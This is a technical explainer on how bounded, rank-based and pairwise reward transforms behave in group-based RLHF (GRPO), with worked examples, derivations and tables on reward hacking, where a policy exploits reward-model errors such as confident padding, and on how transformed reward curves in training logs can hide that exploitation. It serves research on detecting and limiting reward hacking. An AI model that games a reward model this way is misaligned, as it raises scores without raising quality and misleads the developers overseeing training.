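# Bounded, rank-based and pairwise rewards in group-based RLHF

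## How group-based RLHF works and where the three transforms enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons so that it can give new responses numerical scores. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to write high-scoring responses. In group-based RLHF, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each becomes more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with those of the rest of the group.

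A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong, and a policy in long training tends to drift toward the responses whose scores are too high. Researchers have tried to limit this drift by reshaping the score before training uses it. They squeeze it into a fixed range, keep only its rank within the group, or replace it with another model's pairwise comparisons of the responses. If the reward model scores a long, flattering answer too highly, that answer still comes out on top after the scores are squeezed or ranked. Squeezing and ranking change how hard each update pushes toward that answer and how much the policy gains by flattering a little more. It isn't obvious whether reshaping a flawed score can stop a policy from exploiting the flaws or only flattens the reward curve that developers watch.

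### What a reward model learns

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that every item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Write each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and the chance that response y beats response y′ becomes

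P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Developers build the reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, then training it on pairs of responses that people have judged. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

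That loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and an answer about taxes that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.

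This becomes a practical problem when the scores are passed through a nonlinear function. A sigmoid turns scores of 0 and 2 into 0.50 and 0.88. If both scores are shifted up by 10, which fits the comparison data equally well, both come out at practically 1. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying any nonlinear function, which cancels the arbitrary shift. The reference usually comes from the starting model, but other choices are possible. The paper used a high quantile of the starting model's scores for helpfulness and the score of a canned refusal for harmlessness.

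### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model for mathematics. In one step, the current policy writes G responses to a prompt (64 in that report) and the reward model scores each of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

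The result, A_i, is the advantage of response i, and it applies to every token in the response. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's magnitude. A clipping rule discourages any single update from moving the policy far from the one that generated the responses.

If a group of four responses has scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0, the mean is 2 and the centered scores are 3, 0, −1 and −2. Their standard deviation is about 1.87, which gives advantages of 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. The response that scored 2 gets no push in either direction because its score equals the group mean. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, because subtracting the mean removes the reward model's arbitrary zero point without a reference response. *DeepSeekMath* makes a similar point, that comparison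 within a group suits reward models because they learn from comparisons.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the division by the standard deviation, along with a separate division by response length, and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where the rewards hardly differ. In their setting, mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, those are the questions that the policy nearly always or almost never solves. With a learned reward model, scores of 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 turn into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, about as large as those in the group above, although the four scores are nearly equal. GRPO also divides transformed scores by their standard deviation, so the same transform can act differently under GRPO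 and under Dr. GRPO.

The training objective also subtracts a penalty from the expected reward. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Liu and colleagues explain that people who train on learned reward models usually want this because the reward model is accurate on the kind of text it learned from, and a policy that moves far from the reference produces other kinds. When a program checks the answers instead, that worry goes away and developers often drop the penalty. The KL penalty is an older defense against exploitation than the transforms, and it complicates tests of them. If a transform happens to slow the policy's movement away from the reference, the run will look safer simply because the policy has moved less.

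Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, measures each outcome against the prediction of a critic rather than against other responses in a group. The critic is an additional model that learns to predict the reward still to come at each token. It is typically about as large as the policy, so *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with the group mean to save memory and compute. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that very large rewards make the critic's regression targets harder to fit. Capping the reward could therefore help PPO by stabilizing the critic, but this benefit would not carry over to GRPO, which has no critic.

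### Recognizing exploitation

Exploitation, often called reward hacking, means raising the reward model's score through that model's errors, without raising quality. The raw score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality that developers want but cannot measure on every response. To detect exploitation, developers need an outside measure of quality, one that training does not use as its reward, such as human raters, an independent judge or a benchmark.

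Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, identify exploitation by a proxy reward that keeps rising while an outside measure falls, a working criterion that fits most of the field. They train one policy to write a counselor's replies to patients and another to write short stories, each against a reward model for that task, and track a separate benchmark for each. The pattern has been familiar since Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and found that its score rose and then fell as the proxy reward climbed.

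Skalse and colleagues also give a formal definition, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if moving from one policy under consideration to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Almost every useful proxy is hackable by this definition. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that a nontrivial pair is unhackable only if both rewards put all the policies in the same order, which a learned reward model won't do. The practical question is whether a given training run reaches the policies where the two rewards diverge, and how far it continues from there.

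The working criterion can miss exploitation. Quality may stall while the proxy reward climbs, which is exploitation by the definition above but produces no fall. The outside measure may also share the reward model's biases. If both overrate long answers, both curves rise together. The criterion also requires the raw score, because a developer who trains on a sigmoid and plots only that will see the curve level off below 1 whatever happens to the responses.

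### The three transforms

A bounded reward passes the score through a function with a ceiling. In the version that Fu and colleagues call Preference as Reward, the formula is

reward = σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)),

where y_ref is the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula this number is the reward model's own estimate of the chance that y beats the reference. Going from good to excellent then earns little, since a chance of 0.99 cannot rise by more than 0.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues reach a close relative, the logarithm of the same quantity, which has a ceiling at 0 and no floor. They doubt that a learned model can reliably tell a response that beats the reference 99% of the time from one that beats it 99.9% of the time, yet on the raw scale those two lie 2.3 points apart.

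A rank reward depends only on a response's place in its group's order. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, set the advantage directly, with no mean or standard deviation:

A_i = 2 − (rank_i − 1) · 4/(G − 1).

The rank-based transform gives the top response 2, the bottom one −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. The argument for using ranks is that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of two scores is more trustworthy than the distance between them. This is plausible, but the Bradley–Terry loss also trains the distance, which is supposed to reflect how often people would prefer one response to the other. The argument is stronger where the distance no longer reflects this, for instance on text unlike anything in the comparison data.

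The within-group win rate is the share of its group-mates that a response beats:

w_i = (number of group-mates that response i beats) / (G − 1).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced this for image generation in *Pref-GRPO*. A pairwise judge, a model that sees two outputs together and picks the better one, compares every pair in the group, and each output's win rate replaces its score in the ordinary GRPO formula. For text, *MatrixReward* (2026) prints the prompt for such a judge. The prompt contains one dimension of quality, the query and both responses, and the judge chooses A, B or a tie. A tie gives each response half a point, and if the judge sees the pair in both display orders, the two outcomes are averaged.

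Here is the group of four again, with a reference response that scores 1 and win rates that follow the reward model's scores.

| Raw score | GRPO advantage | Sigmoid reward | Rank advantage | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | −1.07 | 0.27 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

Every column keeps the responses in the same order. In the raw scores and GRPO advantages, the top response's lead is three times as large as each gap below it, but in the sigmoid, rank and win-rate columns it is about the same size as the other gaps. Win rates computed from a reward model's scores are rescaled ranks, so the last two columns hold the same information. The rank advantage is four times the win rate, minus 2.

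A pairwise judge adds something only where it disagrees with the reward model about which of two responses is better. A sigmoid or a ranking changes the reward model's scores but keeps their order, even where that order is wrong. A pairwise judge replaces the reward model as the scorer, so it may avoid some of the reward model's errors but introduce others, such as favoring whichever response comes first. Its preferences may also be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can represent. If a team introduces a judge and win rates at the same time and gets a better policy, either change could be responsible.

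A response's rank or win rate also depends on the other responses in its group. The same answer earns a high win rate in a weak group and a low one in a strong group, and the win rates in a group always add up to the same total. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the usual justification for subtracting the group mean assumes that each reward depends on one response alone.

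Working systems can mix these categories. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO on pairwise verdicts in which each response is compared with an anchor response instead of with the other responses in its group. This combines a new scorer with something much like a reference response. The Beam team fixed the display order for each prompt so that any bias toward one position affects the whole group equally and cancels when the group's responses are compared.

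### What the evidence can show

We can derive exactly how a transform changes an update and where training would end up with perfect optimization. These derivations rely on assumptions about the reward model's errors, and the errors a real reward model makes have to be measured.

Controlled experiments hold the reward model and the starting policy fixed and change only the transform. They are the most direct test of whether changing the reward values alone limits exploitation, provided that the outside measure of quality is sound and the runs have moved comparable distances from the starting model. A gold reward model makes quality easy to measure. Aouad and colleagues, for example, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels, so they could compute the "true" reward of any response. But that reward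 is itself a model's output, so the experiment cannot detect flaws that the gold model shares with human raters or with other reward models.

Comparisons between pairwise judges and judges that score one response at a time are relevant to choosing a scorer. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is useful but incomplete evidence, because training pushes the policy toward responses that the judge ranks incorrectly.

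Researchers can also read the policy's outputs and count particular habits, such as opening every reply with "Okay". This is the most direct way to observe exploitation. It can catch problems that a benchmark misses, but it finds only the habits that a person or another model checks for.

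## What each transform does to the update and to the logged reward

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 8. The first three are ordinary answers of about equal quality. The fourth is an exploit. It is no better than the others but contains something the reward model overrates, such as a page of confident padding. The reference response scores 0. With a group this small, we can trace the exploit's effect on each version of the update by hand.

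### One group with an exploit in it

The raw scores have a mean of 5.825 and a population standard deviation of about 1.26. The sigmoid maps them to 0.9933, 0.9939, 0.9945 and 0.9997, and ranking places them fourth, third, second and first. The table gives the resulting advantages, with and without division by the standard deviation.

| Training value | Score 5 | Score 5.1 | Score 5.2 | Score 8 (exploit) |
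|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, divided | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.50 | 1.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.33 | 1.71 |
| Rank, divided | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Raw score, undivided | −0.83 | −0.73 | −0.63 | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid, undivided | −0.0020 | −0.0014 | −0.0008 | 0.0043 |

The sigmoid reduces the exploit's lead over the next response from 2.8 points to about 0.005. Without the division, this cuts the exploit's advantage from 2.18 to 0.004, a factor of roughly 500. With the division, the advantage only falls from 1.73 to 1.71, so the policy moves toward the padding almost as fast as it would without the sigmoid.

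If a transform multiplies every difference within the group by b, it also multiplies the standard deviation by b, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels b from the advantage. The sigmoid nearly does this for scores well above the reference, where σ(s) is close to 1 − e^(−s). Raising all of these scores by c multiplies the differences between their rewards by about e^(−c). The division cancels this factor too, so the advantages stay about the same however far the scores are above the reference.

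The sigmoid's curvature still affects the advantages after the division. The curve flattens as it rises, so it shrinks gaps near the top of a group more than gaps near the bottom. The exploit's lead is 28 times the gap between neighboring ordinary answers in the raw scores, and about 9 times after the sigmoid. That change hardly matters here because the three ordinary answers are so close together that the exploit is an extreme outlier either way. It matters more when the ordinary answers are spread out. With scores of 4, 5, 6 and 8, the exploit's advantage after division falls from 1.52 on raw scores to 0.96 with the sigmoid, and the worst answer becomes the outlier, at −1.63. A sigmoid under GRPO can therefore restrain an exploit by an amount that depends on how widely the other answers in the group vary. It doesn't restrain the exploit more as scores rise, which is what a ceiling is supposed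 to do.

Fu and colleagues designed their sigmoid reward to grow quickly at first and then level off, because they found high rewards more prone to exploitation. They report that it made less difference under GRPO than under PPO, and attribute this to GRPO having no critic to stabilize. Another possible reason is that their GRPO implementation divides the sigmoid rewards by the group's standard deviation. Running GRPO without this division would help distinguish the two explanations.

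The division also removes most of the difference between a sigmoid and the log-sigmoid of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. The two curves have nearly the same shape well above the reference, and the exploit's advantage is 1.71 with either. They differ below the reference, where the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. If the fourth response were gibberish with a score of −8, its advantage before division would be about −0.75 with a sigmoid and −6.0 with a log-sigmoid. After division, both would be about −1.73.

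### The constant in the denominator

Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This constant is negligible for raw scores, but for sigmoid scores it can determine whether the policy keeps learning.

If every score in the group rises by 5, to 10, 10.1, 10.2 and 13, as might happen after long training, the raw and rank advantages stay the same. The sigmoid scores, however, differ only in the fifth decimal place, with a standard deviation of about 0.000017. If the denominator adds a constant of 0.0001 to this standard deviation, the constant makes up most of the total, and the exploit's advantage drops to 0.25.

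| Constant | Exploit's sigmoid advantage, original scores | Same, every score 5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 0.000001 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| 0.0001 | 1.64 | 0.25 |

The open-source training library verl uses 0.000001 by default. It also computes the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G and makes every advantage in a group of four about 13% smaller. With verl's settings, the exploit's advantage in the higher-scoring group is about 1.41. A team using 0.0001 would get about a sixth of that.

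The constant halves the advantages when it equals the group's standard deviation. In a group shaped like this one, that happens when the ordinary answers score about 8 points above the reference with a constant of 0.0001, and about 13 points above with 0.000001. Each hundredfold cut in the constant raises that score by ln(100), or 4.6 points. Even with a constant of zero, the update disappears once every score is more than about 17 points above the reference, because the sigmoid then equals exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and a group of identical rewards produces no update.

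The reward ceiling eventually slows learning under GRPO, but when it does depends on a constant that developers chose for numerical stability. Two teams could both report results for "GRPO with a sigmoid reward" even though the ceiling slowed learning by quite different amounts in their runs.

### Leaving out the division

In verl, developers can turn off division by the group's standard deviation, which gives the Dr. GRPO form of the advantage. The sigmoid's ceiling then works as its designers intended, because small differences in reward produce small advantages. The size of these advantages depends heavily on the reference response's score. If the reference scored 5 instead of 0, the four sigmoid scores would be 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.95, and the exploit's undivided advantage would be 0.32, about 74 times as large as before. Responses resemble the reference early in training, so an exploit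 that the policy finds then is reinforced substantially. Once the whole group scores far above the reference, the sigmoid limits how much further gains in reward can increase the advantage.

Adam-style optimizers, the usual choice for language models, rescale their steps by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking every advantage in a run by the same factor changes the steps very little. An advantage of 0.004 therefore doesn't make the policy move 500 times more slowly. But the sigmoid does give prompts whose responses are still near the reference more weight than prompts whose responses are far above it. It also makes the KL penalty larger relative to the rewards, because the penalty doesn't shrink with them.

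Some implementations, including one of verl's options, subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to make recommendations, compares this with ordinary GRPO. Dividing within each group, as ordinary GRPO does, gives every group the same total of squared advantages, however much its rewards vary, while dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes a group's total proportional to its share of the reward variance.

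In a batch where half the groups are like the original one, with the reference at 0, and half are like the version with the reference at 5, the standard deviation is about 0.13. The exploit gets an advantage of 0.03 in the high-scoring groups and 2.44 in the groups near the reference. The sigmoid still limits the exploit's advantage in the high-scoring groups because the groups near the reference keep the batch's standard deviation from shrinking. Once every group scores far above the reference, the standard deviation shrinks too, and the exploit's advantage returns to 1.71.

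Much of what people know about dropping the division comes from rewards of 0 or 1, where the choice matters less. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that in groups of eight with at least one hit and one miss, the sample standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535. Choosing between the group's standard deviation and the batch's as the divisor can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of 1.51 at most. By contrast, the standard deviations of the two sigmoid groups in the mixed batch differ by a factor of 74.

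*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, which helps when the curvature of the objective differs between prompts and changes over training. In experiments on synthetic tasks and GSM8K (grade-school math problems), dividing made training more stable. A developer who drops the division to make a sigmoid effective may lose some of that stability. The experiments don't show whether this is worthwhile with a learned reward model, where a less stable run may still exploit the reward model less.

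### The limit that GRPO already imposes

Under ordinary GRPO, one extremely high raw reward-model score can't dominate the update, because no advantage can exceed √(G − 1).

To prove the bound, let d be the top response's deviation from the group mean. Deviations from the mean sum to zero, so the other G − 1 deviations sum to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then d²/(G − 1). All G squares therefore sum to at least d² + d²/(G − 1), or d²·G/(G − 1). Dividing by G gives a variance of at least d²/(G − 1), so d divided by the standard deviation is at most √(G − 1). The top response reaches this limit exactly when all the others tie.

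In a group of four, the advantage cannot exceed √3, about 1.732, and the exploit in the worked group already has an advantage of 1.729. If the reward model had scored it 8 million instead of 8, its advantage would have risen by 0.003. Dividing by the group's standard deviation already limits the effect of extreme scores, so capping the reward can do little more to limit it.

The top response can reach this limit however small its lead is. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers a group of G responses whose rewards are all equal except one, which is higher by δ. With the sample standard deviation, that response gets an advantage of (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 in a group of eight, whatever δ is. If the rewards differ only by estimation noise, the advantages are still full-sized, and chance determines their signs.

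Ranks have a lower limit. Without ties, the ranks 1 to G have a variance of (G² − 1)/12, and the top response is (G − 1)/2 places from the middle. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation gives a top advantage of

√(3(G − 1)/(G + 1)),

which is always below √3. In a group of four that is 1.34.

| Group size | Highest possible advantage, raw scores | Top advantage, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
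| 4 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 1.63 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 1.71 |

So ranking reduces the push toward a lone exploit by 22% in a group of four and by 78% in a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used. An experiment on ranks with small groups may therefore understate their effect in large ones. The reduction isn't guaranteed when responses tie. If 63 of the 64 responses tie and share an average rank, the remaining one still gets an advantage of 7.94.

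Ranks also change how the update treats the three ordinary answers. With raw scores, the exploit pulls the group mean above all three, so the update makes each one less likely, including the best. With ranks, the best ordinary answer, which scored 5.2, gets an advantage of 0.45, a quarter of the group's total positive advantage.

### Groups of two, and groups of two kinds

The first row of the table holds for any transform that keeps the order of the scores. For two responses with scores a < b and any strictly increasing function f, f(a) and f(b) are each (f(b) − f(a))/2 from their mean, which is also their population standard deviation. The advantages are therefore −1 and 1 whatever f is, apart from the effect of the small constant. Gao and colleagues also note that in groups of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference. A team that trains with two responses per prompt and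 divides by the standard deviation cannot learn anything from comparing raw scores with sigmoids or ranks, because all three give the same update.

A similar collapse can happen in bigger groups. Suppose an exploit adds the same large amount to the score of any response that contains it, and the responses otherwise score alike. The rewards then take only two values, and still do after any increasing transform. For that case, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the advantages depend only on the counts. If k of the N responses have the higher reward, each of them gets √((N − k)/k), and each of the others gets −√(k/(N − k)). *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) reaches a matching result for a question with two possible answers and a very large group, where the sign of the reward difference matters but its size does not.

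These formulas describe how an exploit could spread through a group of eight responses. When one response contains it, that response gets an advantage of 2.65. When four contain it, each gets 1. When seven contain it, each gets 0.38, and the one without it gets −2.65, the lowest advantage possible in a group of eight. A sigmoid doesn't change these numbers until the constant in the denominator becomes significant. Without the division, and with rewards of 0 and 1, a single response with the exploit gets 0.875 instead of 2.65, the nearly threefold reduction that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports for groups of eight.

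Ranking gives a different result if the reward model's scores vary even slightly among the seven exploiting responses. It then spreads those seven from −1.09 to 1.53 and gives the one honest response −1.53. The update pushes less hard against the honest response and makes three of the exploiting responses less likely. But ranking orders the seven by whatever small score differences happen to exist between them.

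### Win rates and very small differences

When a group has no ties, as in the earlier example with scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0, win rates computed from scores are rescaled ranks. In a group of G responses, the one in place k has a win rate of (G − k)/(G − 1), which is linear in k. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives exactly the same advantages as ranks do. Without the division, the two sets of advantages differ only by a constant factor, which acts much like a change of learning rate.

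This holds only for win rates that count wins. A team could instead average the Bradley–Terry probabilities that a response beats each of the others in its group. In the worked group, the exploit would average 0.95 and the others 0.32, 0.35 and 0.38. After division by the group's standard deviation, the exploit's advantage would be 1.73, as with raw scores. Two methods described as "win rates from a reward model" can therefore treat an outlier differently.

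Ranks keep the update at full size however close the scores are. Scores of 5, 5.0001, 5.0002 and 5.0003 have the same ranks as 5, 6, 7 and 8, so they give the same advantages, from −1.34 to 1.34. GRPO on raw scores does nearly the same because it divides by the group's standard deviation, but a developer can switch the division off, and the constant in the denominator shrinks the advantages when scores are very close. Neither makes the update smaller for close scores when the rewards are ranks, because the spread of ranks depends only on the size of the group. The constant stays negligible, and without the division a win rate still puts the top response half a point above the mean on every prompt.

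This matters for exploitation because reward models make small errors as well as large ones. If a reward model adds a hundredth of a point per extra paragraph to four equally good answers, the longest gets only a tiny advantage from raw scores that aren't divided by the group's standard deviation. With ranks, it gets as strong a push as a much better answer would. Random noise in the ranking tends to cancel over many prompts, but a consistent preference for length adds up. Ranking therefore limits the damage from one large error but magnifies the damage from many small errors in the same direction. The "illusory advantage" argument for win rates objects to inflating tiny score gaps, but win rates computed from the same scores inflate them too.

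Judges that score responses one at a time on a coarse scale produce many exact ties. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that such judges often give the top mark to several translations of clearly different quality. When every response in the group gets the same mark, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *GRRM* instead uses a judge that reads the whole group before assigning scores.

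### What the training log shows

Developers usually monitor a run by plotting the average reward. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for a widely used implementation, lists the logged metrics as the average reward, the output of each reward function, the average standard deviation within groups, the KL divergence and the response length. If a developer applies the sigmoid or the ranking inside the reward function, the logged reward is the transformed value.

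A sigmoid reward levels off by design. Suppose the typical response climbs from 0 to 5 points above the reference in the first half of a run and from 5 to 10 in the second half. The logged reward rises from 0.50 to 0.993 and then to 0.99995. On a plot, training looks finished in the second half, although the raw score rises as much as in the first. The updates may stay close to full size throughout this flat stretch if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the pressure to raise the score further drops, but the plot looks the same.

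Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training when the reward curve levels off, which avoids repeated outside evaluations. In their experiments, the policy still had a high win rate against the starting model around that point. This may be a reasonable rule for a reward model and task on which someone has already checked it. But the plateau only indicates that the reward model now scores nearly every response above the reference, which can happen because the responses are good or because they are padded.

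With ranks or within-group win rates, the logged average reward is flat from the first step. Each pairwise comparison awards one point, which is split in a tie, so the average win rate in any group is always one half. The average rank is always (G + 1)/2. If there are no ties, the standard deviation is fixed too, at 0.37 for win rates in a group of four. A policy could improve greatly or collapse into gibberish without changing either value. If a judge gives no points for a tie, the average does change, but it only reflects how often responses tie.

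The policy still learns while the average win rate stays constant, because GRPO makes each group's winners more likely. Gao and colleagues consider the constant average harmless when the win rate is the only reward. When a developer adds the win rate to an ordinary reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting, GRPO gives the win rate G/(G − 1) times its intended weight, which is a third too much in a group of four.

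A sigmoid also shrinks the logged within-group standard deviation as scores rise, which can look as if the responses were becoming more alike. The training library Swift logs the proportion of samples whose group has a reward standard deviation of zero, as a sign of a lack of diversity. This metric would not count the higher-scoring version of the worked group, whose standard deviation is 0.000017, even though a constant of 0.0001 has already removed 85% of the exploit's advantage.

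The remedy is to log the raw score separately. When Choi and colleagues train on ranks, they plot the reward model's average score on both training and validation prompts. Hugging Face's software accepts several reward functions with different weights and records each one, so a developer can give the raw score zero weight and plot it without training on it. The developer can keep the reward model's arbitrary zero points from moving the curve by subtracting the reference response's score and using the same prompts each time. Good answers also raise the raw score, so the developer still needs an outside measure to compare it with.

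A pairwise judge produces no raw score to log. Judges that score a whole group together have a similar problem because, as Yang and colleagues point out, their scores have no common scale across groups. A developer can instead have the judge compare current responses with a fixed set saved from the starting model, and log the win rate. This win rate can rise, though it too will flatten as it approaches 100%, and any bias in the judge will push it up along with the training reward.

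## What theory says about where training ends up

A transform can shrink every update without changing the policy that training moves toward. To identify that policy, we can assume training continues until it reaches the optimum for its objective. No real run gets that far, but the optimum shows which transforms weaken the incentive to exploit the reward and which only slow training down.

### Without a KL penalty

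With no KL penalty, the best policy for a prompt always writes the response with the highest reward. A strictly increasing transform of the reward doesn't change which response that is. If a page of confident padding has the highest raw score, it also has the highest sigmoid reward and the top rank, so training on any of the three ends with the policy writing that page every time.

The same thing happens without training when a developer samples N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them has no effect. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that the procedure is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons when N is well chosen, but that it remains open to exploitation when N is large.

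Suppose one response in 1,000 is an exploit that the reward model ranks first and people would rank last. The reward model is wrong only about pairs that contain one exploit, so it gets 99.8% of pairs right. Yet the response it ranks highest is an exploit 1% of the time when it picks from 10 responses, 63% of the time when it picks from 1,000, and almost always when it picks from 10,000. Sriraman and Block leave the scores unchanged and penalize choosing responses that the original model was unlikely to write.

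A transform that preserves the ranking of responses can still change the ranking of policies by average reward. For example, one writing habit might always score 0.8 above the reference, while another scores 10 above it in one response out of ten and ties with it otherwise. The second habit has the higher average raw score, 1.0 to 0.8, but after a sigmoid the first has the higher average, 0.69 to 0.55. If the policy can't reliably produce the top response, a sigmoid may therefore steer it toward steady, modest gains rather than occasional large ones.

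### The optimum with a KL penalty

Write f(r) for the transformed reward and π_ref for the starting policy. For one prompt, training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y)·f(r(y)) − β Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Now define a policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(f(r(y))/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for f(r(y)) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

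KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the optimum. Under π*, each response's probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Here the choice of f matters a great deal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds of one response against another can grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β). The policy's total movement has a limit too. The optimum must do at least as well as the starting policy, which pays no penalty, so

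E_π*[f] − β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_π_ref[f].

The two average rewards differ by at most 1, and therefore the KL divergence is at most 1/β.

| β | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3 × 10^43 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 7 × 10^86 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms. If the reference response is sampled from the starting model, the average starting reward is exactly 0.5 and all the limits halve.

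Picking the best of N responses moves a policy about ln N − 1 nats from the starting model, so 10 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 60,000. Gao and colleagues trained a policy on open-ended prompts with GRPO and no KL penalty. It ended 123 nats from its starting model, so a limit of 200 nats would not have constrained it.

A limit of ten nats mainly constrains rare exploits. If a fraction p of the starting policy's responses already show some habit, making it universal takes ln(1/p) nats. A habit found in one response out of 20, as padding could easily be, needs only 3 nats to become universal.

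A sigmoid does more than limit overall movement, as two example prompts illustrate. All scores are relative to the reference. On the easy prompt, 90% of the starting policy's answers are mediocre and score 0, 9% are good and score 5, and 1% are an exploit that scores 8. On the hard prompt, the policy never writes a good answer, so 99% of its answers score 0 and 1% are the exploit. The formula for π* gives the exploit's final share on each prompt.

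| Reward | β | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Sigmoid | 0.1 | 10% | 60% |
| Sigmoid | 0.005 | 28% | 100% |

On the easy prompt, a good answer already earns 0.993 out of a possible 1, so the exploit can add at most 0.007. This small gain restrains the exploit even at β = 0.005, where the limit on how far the policy can move is far too loose to matter. On the hard prompt, the exploit is the only way to beat the reference, and it earns nearly the full reward under the sigmoid.

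Some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. Near a score of zero, the sigmoid has a slope of one quarter, so for small differences in score, β = 0.1 with a sigmoid is like β = 0.4 with raw scores. In PPO training, Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate against the starting model, and that lowering a hard cap on the reward had a similar effect. A fair test of the sigmoid's shape would require tuning β separately for raw and transformed scores.

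### Why the limit fails under ordinary GRPO

The 1/β limit comes from weighing a reward of at most 1 against a penalty of fixed strength. GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. For large groups, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* shows that this is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation. In the earlier group with raw scores of 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 8, the sigmoid rewards have a standard deviation of 0.0025. A β of 0.1 then acts like 0.00025, which would put the limit at about 4,000 nats.

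The same paper derives the end point of training for a question with two possible answers. With large groups, the higher-reward answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99% at β = 0.1, no matter how rarely the starting policy gave it. The end point depends on the sign of the reward gap but not its size, so passing the rewards through a sigmoid doesn't change it.

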